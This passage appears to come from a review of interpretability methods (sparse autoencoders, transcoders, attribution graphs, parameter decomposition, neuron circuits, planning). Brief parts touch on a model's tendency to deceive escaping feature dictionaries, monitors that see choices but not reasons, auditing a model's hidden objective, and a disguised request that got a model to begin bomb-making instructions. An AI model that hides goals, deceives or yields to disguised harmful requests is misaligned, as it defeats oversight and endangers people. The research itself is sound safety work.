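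The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can always exclude a counterexample from the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and set of texts. They also ask researchers to specify whether they claim a model forms a linear representation or uses one. Probes can support the first claim, but the second requires an intervention. Such results are a good reason to look for a particular direction, but they can't show that a model has no other kinds of features.

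### Explicit and tacit representation

Smith also argues that a model may have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere, whether as a direction or a circle. The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A representation is explicit if some part of a system stands for the thing represented, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price. It is tacit if the system acts in accordance with a fact or rule that no part of it stands for.

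*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes how a female cricket finds a mate. Her tracheal tube mainly transmits songs of the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and move toward its source. As a result, she seems to recognize the song of her own species, work out where it is coming from and plan a route, but a researcher who looked inside her for a map of her surroundings would not find one.

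Dennett argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player chooses moves by consulting a mental picture of the board. We would then have to explain how the player chooses a move from that picture, which is much the same problem. If every such explanation required another explicit representation, the chain would never end, so at some point a mechanism must respond in the right way without consulting one.

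Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible sequences of future moves. AlphaZero might choose move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. The network may explicitly represent some of what makes a position strong, but a complete list of its features would not include the reason for this choice, which depends on the whole search.

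The same could be true of goals. Animals behave in many ways as if trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though most of them surely have no representation of that goal. If a language model's tendency to deceive resulted from many small habits in this way, even a perfect dictionary might have no latent for it.

AlphaZero shows that tacit computation can produce goal-directed behavior, but not that language models work this way. Language models have no built-in tree search, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal one in their weights. Smith also accepts that some variable probably has to record the chosen move. A monitor could use that variable to detect what the system had chosen, but not why. Determining which plans and goals language models represent explicitly requires experiments, some of which are described in later sections.

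So the premise that models represent everything explicitly is doubtful, and no experiment on individual features could establish it. But it is well established that models represent many important things explicitly.

### Meanings that depend on the rest of the model

The premise that people can understand each direction separately has a practical motive. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of a model, and they saw no way to search or understand it unless it breaks down into independent parts that people can understand one at a time.

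Smith calls this premise the monosemanticity assumption and points out that it doesn't follow from the linear representation hypothesis. A model could compute entirely with directions, many of which match no human concept.

Even for a familiar concept like dogs, it isn't obvious whether a dictionary should have one latent for all dogs, a separate latent for each breed, or both. Making the dictionary larger doesn't settle the question. As Smith notes, a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

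Action components provide more direct evidence against this premise. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium stopped working when researchers removed LayerNorm. Only the connections to later features showed how the two features for "green" differed.

The label "Arabic text" on Smith's latent, described earlier, doesn't show how the model recognizes Arabic. This matters for a guarantee because two mechanisms that give the same result on ordinary text can give different results on unusual text. A feature that responds to Arabic letters might also fire on Persian, which uses nearly the same alphabet, while one that responds to grammar might fire on Arabic written in Latin letters. A reader couldn't predict either case from the label alone.

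Many latents have labels that predict fairly well when the latent fires, so the premise holds for many triggers on ordinary text. It is much less reliable for a latent's effects, which depend on the components that read its output.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Even if a model did represent everything as directions with clear meanings, a dictionary might not find those directions, because SAE training ignores how later layers use the activations. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research made this argument in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which summarize statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A good set of features of the activations describes them as briefly as possible, while a good set of features of the model makes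 the connections between features in different layers as simple as possible.

Olah gives an example from image recognition. In the layer just before the one where a network detects dog heads, it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these to predict dog heads very accurately, so the earlier layer would appear to have a dog-head detector, though it is better understood as not having one yet.

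Chughtai and Bushnaq describe four ways a dictionary can go wrong. An imaginary model that reads descriptions of colored shapes can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a model reads texts in which an object's size is related to its exact shade by a complicated curve. The model treats size and shade as unrelated, but its activations still follow the curve because it computes them from these texts. A dictionary could therefore include latents for a pattern the model never uses. Real text reflects a vast number of such patterns, and no finite model can use them all.

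The dictionary could also divide a property differently from the model. Shades of color vary continuously, and an SAE might split them into 500 narrow ranges. The model might use only 100 ranges, most of them broad, with narrower ones between red and orange because a later decision depends on those distinctions. Few of the SAE's latents would then match the model's ranges.

Combinations cause a different kind of error. Suppose that the only objects are red or blue and square or circular, and that the model adds one vector of length 1 for an object's color and another, at right angles to it, for its shape. A red square is then $r + s$. A dictionary with separate latents for the two colors and the two shapes needs two active latents for each object, with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with a latent for each combination needs only one:

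$$r + s = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{r+s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The vector in parentheses has length 1, so the activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct every object perfectly. Sparsity favors the dictionary of combinations, whether the SAE counts active latents or sums their activations. But if later layers read color and shape separately, then color and shape are the model's features, and the SAE has learned combinations such as "red square" instead. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment in which SAEs learned combinations of this kind.

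SAEs sometimes learn separate latents for colors and shapes instead of latents for their combinations. If three colors and three shapes were present at once in every possible pairing, 6 separate latents would be active, compared with 9 combination latents, so the SAE would learn the separate ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that an SAE learns whichever description is sparser, while the model may use either one.

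Computations can also leave by-products in the activations. Suppose that the model calculates the area of a square from the length $x$ of its side, using three neurons:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

$$\text{area} = a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3$$

For a side of 3, the activations are 3, 2 and 1, and the area is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The formula is exact for sides of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next layer's output depends only on the activations' component along the direction (1, 2, 2). Sides of 1, 2 and 3 produce the activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and nothing in these vectors singles out that direction. The first neuron is the most active in all three, although the next layer gives it the least weight.

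If the model did nothing else, a researcher would quickly find this direction in the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a harder case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions and each function uses ten neurons. The functions must share neurons, so their by-products overlap. The resulting latents might even look interpretable, because each would be loosely related to some task.

A reader of the post pointed out that gradients would reveal the direction in the simple case. The gradient of the area with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) wherever the formula applies. This supports the main argument, because a gradient contains information about later computation that the activations lack. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information of this kind, such as activations from several layers. Their organization was also working on parameter decomposition, which tries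 to break a model's weights into simpler parts.

Another reader objected that a dictionary doesn't have to match the model's own features to be useful. Someone with latents for "red square" and "red circle" could combine their effects to estimate the effect of "red", and would at least know which concepts the model represents. The reply was that the same defense would apply to individual neurons, which describe a layer's activations perfectly but are still hard to understand. The reader's point is convincing if the goal is to find out whether a model represents a concept. But the wrong units can turn one simple connection into hundreds of small ones, which makes it harder to explain how the model produces a behavior.

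### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by testing whether labels predict when its latents fire. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether this test reveals when a dictionary comes from an untrained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

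One random version used Pythia's weights from before training. In another, the researchers replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third was the same except that it kept the trained vectors for looking up and scoring tokens. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

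For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote labels from activating examples. To score a label, it then judged whether the latent fired on the marked tokens in a set of passages. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

The control suggests that random models do so well because each token still gets the same starting vector every time, and the layers don't erase this information. A latent can therefore fire reliably on one word, which makes the latent easy to label.

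Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests that the latents there represent more than particular words. In random models, the spread was usually lower and didn't increase in this way. So the dictionaries differed in a way that the standard score didn't reflect. This result shows that a high average label score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

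Accurate reconstruction isn't strong evidence either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were active on about 6% of samples and others on only a few in a million. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features.

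Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on tests of labeling, probing and editing. In one version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. This still leaves room for learning, because a vector of length 1 can have a component of length up to 0.6 in a new direction. The comparison shows that the tests are not very demanding, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

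### Finding examples and ruling out behavior

These results give little support to the premise that a large enough dictionary contains every feature. The size of a complete list is also uncertain. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if every feature is a direction that later layers can read linearly. The premise is defensible only in a weaker form, that dictionaries contain some of a model's features, and probably more of the common ones than the rare ones.

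An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Smith distinguishes between looking for examples of worrying behavior, which requires only that the model represent some of it explicitly, and giving an exhaustive guarantee, which requires all three premises. To illustrate the difference, suppose that 20 features are involved in some harmful behavior and that a dictionary has an independent 8% chance of containing each one. The chance that it contains at least one is

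$$1 - 0.92^{20} \approx 0.81$$

The chance that the dictionary contains all 20 relevant features is about 1 in $10^{22}$, so it could not support a guarantee. It would probably contain at least one of them, which would provide a lead, but the chance of this would be lower if the relevant features were rare.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for this exploratory use of dictionaries. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) describes a successful example, in which a team had to identify a language model's hidden objective. The team prompted the model to behave in potentially concerning ways, noted which SAE features fired, and looked at the training examples where the same features fired. This quickly led them to the objective. If they had found nothing, they could not have concluded that the model had no hidden objective, because their dictionary might have lacked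 the relevant feature or the model might have pursued the objective without representing it explicitly.

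## Methods that trace the computation between features

Even an incomplete dictionary may contain a feature for unfamiliar names. Finding this feature would show that a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but not how an unfamiliar name leads the model to apologize instead of guessing an answer. To explain that, researchers have to trace how features affect one another and the output.

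SAEs are poorly suited to tracing the computation between features, because each one describes the activations at a single place in the model. Suppose one SAE covers the vector entering an MLP and another covers the vector leaving it. Thousands of neurons lie between the two, and which are active depends on the text. The effect of a latent in the first SAE on a latent in the second can therefore vary with the text.

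### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training penalizes prediction errors and, as in an SAE, too much activity among the latents. Once every MLP has a transcoder, we can calculate how latent $i$ directly affects the input of a later latent $j$ at the same token. If we treat the normalization as constant, the effect is

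$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product is the virtual weight described earlier, and only the activation depends on the text. If the dot product is −0.5 and latent $i$ has an activation of 4, latent $i$ lowers the input of latent $j$ by 2. A reader can therefore tell from a negative dot product that one latent can suppress another, but could not learn this from the passages that activate the two latents.

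*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the model. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for what a linear map can't. This made the latents more interpretable for a given loss in the model's prediction quality.

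### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. If several layers in a row strengthen the same direction, one feature can account for all of them, which makes the circuit simpler.

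The team trained such a transcoder, with 10 million features, on an 18-layer research model and used it to replace all the MLPs. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

A replacement whose output differs from the model's this often can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the result reproduces the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features interact as the model's own parts do.

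With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph. The nodes are active features, tokens of the prompt, errors and possible output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the input of $t$, including what attention heads carry between tokens. A negative edge means that $s$ suppresses $t$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain where they come from.

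Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by only 20%. They then group similar features by hand and test the resulting hypothesis by changing the features in the original model.

The graphs predict such changes fairly well over short distances. Estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablations. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model and in the fixed version had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. They reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring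 the insides of models.

### How a familiar name suppresses "can't answer"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. But when the researchers gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

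The central nodes in the graph for the apology are a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on nearly any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group directly, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat format adds 5 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and a known answer subtracts 6. For the unfamiliar name Batkin, the input is 5 + 2 = 7, so the feature fires, while for Jordan it is 5 − 6 = −1, so the feature stays off and the model answers.

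Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The circuit also helps explain a natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, although it hadn't learned the answer. When the team strongly inhibited these features, the model declined to answer.

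The label "known entity" describes only what triggers these features. The negative edges in the graph show that the features switch off a default response. So a method based on features can reveal suppression, at least in this case. But the account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

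Finding the suppression also required two prompts. A graph normally includes only active features, so a fully suppressed feature is missing from it. The researchers knew which features to look for in the Jordan case because those had been active in the Batkin case. Without a contrasting prompt, they would have had to search through millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones turn on.

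### What the graphs hold fixed

Fixing the normalization divisor hides most of what an entropy neuron does. Suppose that a component with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_c$ to the final vector $x$, and that normalization divides by $S$. If we fold the other parts of the normalization into the unembedding, the logit of token $w$ is $z_w = (u_w \cdot x)/S$, and it changes with $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial a} = \frac{u_w \cdot w_c}{S} - \frac{z_w}{S}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

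An attribution graph includes the first term but not the second. For an entropy neuron, the first term is close to zero and the second accounts for most of the neuron's effect. A transcoder could still learn a feature that writes in the same direction as the neuron, and the graph could show what activates that feature. But the feature would have almost no edges to the output, so pruning would probably remove it. The omission matters less for the entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma, which act less through the divisor.

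Attribution graphs omit the effect of attention deactivation neurons for a similar reason. Anthropic divides an attention head into an OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves, and a QK circuit, which determines where it attends. Attribution graphs include the OV circuit but treat the attention pattern produced by the QK circuit as given. Attention deactivation neurons switch a head off by changing where it attends, so their effect can't appear as an edge. For GPT-2's copy suppression head, a graph could show the head lowering the logit of "love", but not that the head attended to that word because the model was predicting it.

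Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem when studying a disguised request that led Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb. After one sentence, the model began the next with "However" and refused to continue. Features for the start of a sentence seemed to contribute to the refusal. When the team set these features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without "However". When the attention patterns were allowed to change, the same intervention made the model continue to comply. The features therefore mattered for the refusal, but mainly through their effect on attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

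The missing divisors may also make the graphs less accurate in general. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing divisors are why the fixed version often gets the size of an intervention's effect badly wrong in later layers, even when the direction is roughly right. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Tracing why a head attends

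Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If both come from sums of features, the score breaks down into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

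Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the token doing the attending, and $g_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the token receiving attention. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

The features come from SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This avoids having to track the routes between distant transcoder features, which can pass through several attention heads and are too numerous to follow one by one. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the results may apply only to the prompt under study.

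In one test, given a passage about Aunt Sally that ended with a second "Aunt", Haiku predicted "Sally". The earlier kind of graph showed only that the prediction came from the first "Sally". The new analysis showed that the responsible heads attend to names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from what these heads could match, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

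In another test, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The earlier graphs summed the contributions of all heads, which hid the main difference between the two cases. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the color fit, and another group did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

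This method could in principle find a feature that switches a head off, because the feature would raise the head's attention score for the first token. But researchers choose which heads to inspect by how much each contributes to the edges of a graph, and an inactive head contributes little. Kamath and colleagues say they can't yet find important inhibitory effects automatically. The method also still treats normalization as linear, so it doesn't reveal entropy neurons.

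*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. It uses a single run of the original model and needs no replacement model or patching.

### When a transcoder learns a different mechanism

An SAE only has to describe activations, but a transcoder has to reproduce a computation, and it may do so in a different way from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

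$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied data learned this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of the examples were copies of one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognized this input and produced the whole output at once, though the original network has no such mechanism. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

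The two mechanisms give the same output for the repeated input, but not for nearby ones. Suppose the new feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and the feature writes this value to all three outputs. For the inputs (1, 1, 1), the activation is 1 and the outputs are correct. For (0.9, 1, 1), the activation is 0.9, so the outputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 1, 1).

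Olah found that the problem mostly disappeared when training also penalized differences between the two networks' slopes (how fast each output changes with each input). This is an informal result from one small example, and Olah doesn't expect the slopes to match perfectly in models with superposition.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The paper uses a small network with a known circuit, in which the first layer computes whether two inputs differ and whether two others differ, and the second layer computes whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the second layer's output from the original inputs, without using the intermediate results.

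The sparsity penalty partly explains this, because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, while two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. Where the penalty is roughly proportional to length, one early feature that writes to both layers incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features.

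The usual measures don't reveal this problem. Ameisen and colleagues scored how much of the influence in a graph comes from features rather than error nodes. With dictionaries of 10 million features, cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61 on the stricter of their two scores, and single-layer transcoders reached 0.37. A transcoder that skips a real intermediate step could still score well, because the score doesn't measure whether the model computes in the steps the graph shows.

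### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the model's own weights instead of training a replacement for its layers. It aims to express the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, both from 2025, recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Another team applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

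Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete, though small, language model. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Here $V_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $U_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and run the model with the changed weights. A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays unchanged, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be partly or completely removed. If the estimates are right, none of these changes should affect the output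 much.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when an optimizer chooses the most damaging values of $m_c$ and when the values are random. The third penalizes high values of $g_c$, so that the model needs few pieces at once. The fourth further penalizes pieces that are needed often, so that training tends to separate unrelated mechanisms. The fifth keeps $\Delta$ small.

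Testing many combinations matters when components oppose each other. Suppose a copying component raises a logit by 2 and another component suppresses the copying by lowering the logit by 2. Removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary components at once could discard the pair. VPD also tests removing one without the other, which changes the logit by 2, so it has to count both as necessary.

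VPD also lets attention patterns and normalization respond when it changes the weights. Unlike in an attribution graph, a piece can therefore count as necessary even if it affects the output only through attention patterns or only through normalization.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices, into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each token. Increasing the number of available pieces hardly changed how many VPD used, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. Most of the pieces that determine where the attention heads attend were spread over several heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have divided them.

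The decomposition still loses much of the model's performance. The original model had a loss of 2.71, which rose to 2.84 with random values of $m_c$ and to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the pieces with $g_c$ above zero. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The optimizer could also break the decomposition by searching for damaging values of $m_c$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160 steps. Removing all the weight matrices gives about 67. These results leave considerable doubt about whether the pieces labeled unnecessary are in fact unnecessary, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable.

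When each method used its standard training objective, VPD kept more of the model's performance than transcoders with equally few active units. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective. Some of VPD's pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative, much as a gated neuron can have opposite effects in different texts.

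### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need new units at all. They looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are", in Llama 3.1 8B. To measure how well a circuit $C$ works alone, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

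$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units fixed. If the full model scores 4, the fixed one 0 and the circuit 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The same formula, applied to everything except the circuit, should give a result near 0. Otherwise the circuit has left out parts that can do the task without it.

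Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect results on both tests, making them about as small as circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons' activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap. Experiments with Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the conclusion.

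The team also repeated a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons were important, and the team sorted 23 of them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

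Neurons avoid the reconstruction errors of a dictionary because they are part of the original model. But even a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons, and a neuron that is essential for verb agreement can also do something unrelated in other texts. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their method also holds attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed while estimating importance, so it could miss entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons. They test the finished circuit in the original model with nothing held fixed. If a missed neuron mattered for the task, this test could show that something was missing, but not which neuron.

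### Choosing between the methods

The main differences are in what each method breaks the model into, what it holds fixed and what it leaves unexplained.

| Method | Unit | Held fixed | Left unexplained | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues; Lindsey and colleagues) | Transcoder feature | Attention patterns and normalization divisors | Error nodes and the causes of attention | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
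| Graphs with attention analysis (Kamath and colleagues) | SAE latent | Normalization, treated as linear | Errors and much of the competition between tokens for attention | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| VPD (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Piece of a weight matrix | Nothing during ablations | Lost performance and remaining weights | 67 million parameters |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | MLP neuron | Attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of each neuron's gate, but only while selecting neurons | Effects of neurons outside the circuit | 9 billion parameters |

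Researchers can use attribution graphs to test whether one concept suppresses another in a large model, ideally with a second prompt in which the suppressed feature is active. An ordinary ablation is more informative about confidence or the switching of attention heads. Comparing it with an ablation that holds the divisor or attention pattern fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did with the divisor, measures the part of the effect that the graphs leave out. VPD includes such effects, but researchers have not yet shown that it works on a model close to the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

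## Where plans, decisions and goals are found inside models

The circuits described so far each lead to a single word or a short reply. Goal-directed behavior takes many steps, and a researcher trying to explain it might look for any of four things. Suppose an agent, meaning a system that acts repeatedly to carry out a task, has to push a box onto a target:

| What a researcher might find | Example |
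|---|---|
| Represented outcome | The position of the target |
| Plan | "Push left twice, then up" |
| Decision variable | "Push left now" |
| Selection process | The computation that rules out a blocked route and settles on another |

A network can store an outcome, a plan or a decision in its activations. A probe may be able to detect it there, but researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it affects behavior. A selection process is a computation the network carries out, so to describe one, researchers have to explain how the weights turn one set of activations into the next.

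### Writing toward a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise most of that line and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

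When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". The same intervention had no effect at any other token. The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

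The features also affected the words in between. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". So the last word is stored in advance and helps shape the line. In the table's terms, though, it is closer to a represented outcome than to a plan, since nobody found a stored sequence of the words leading up to it. The team found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the dictionary lacks some of the features.

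In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) separate planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would be only forward planning.

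One test of planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Only the largest model reliably chose the right article. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected the choice. The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the model's default.

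The same models planned less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and injected features for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The intervention also changed the wording before the rhyme, but with the injection still in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording. These results are evidence of forward planning but show little sign of backward planning.

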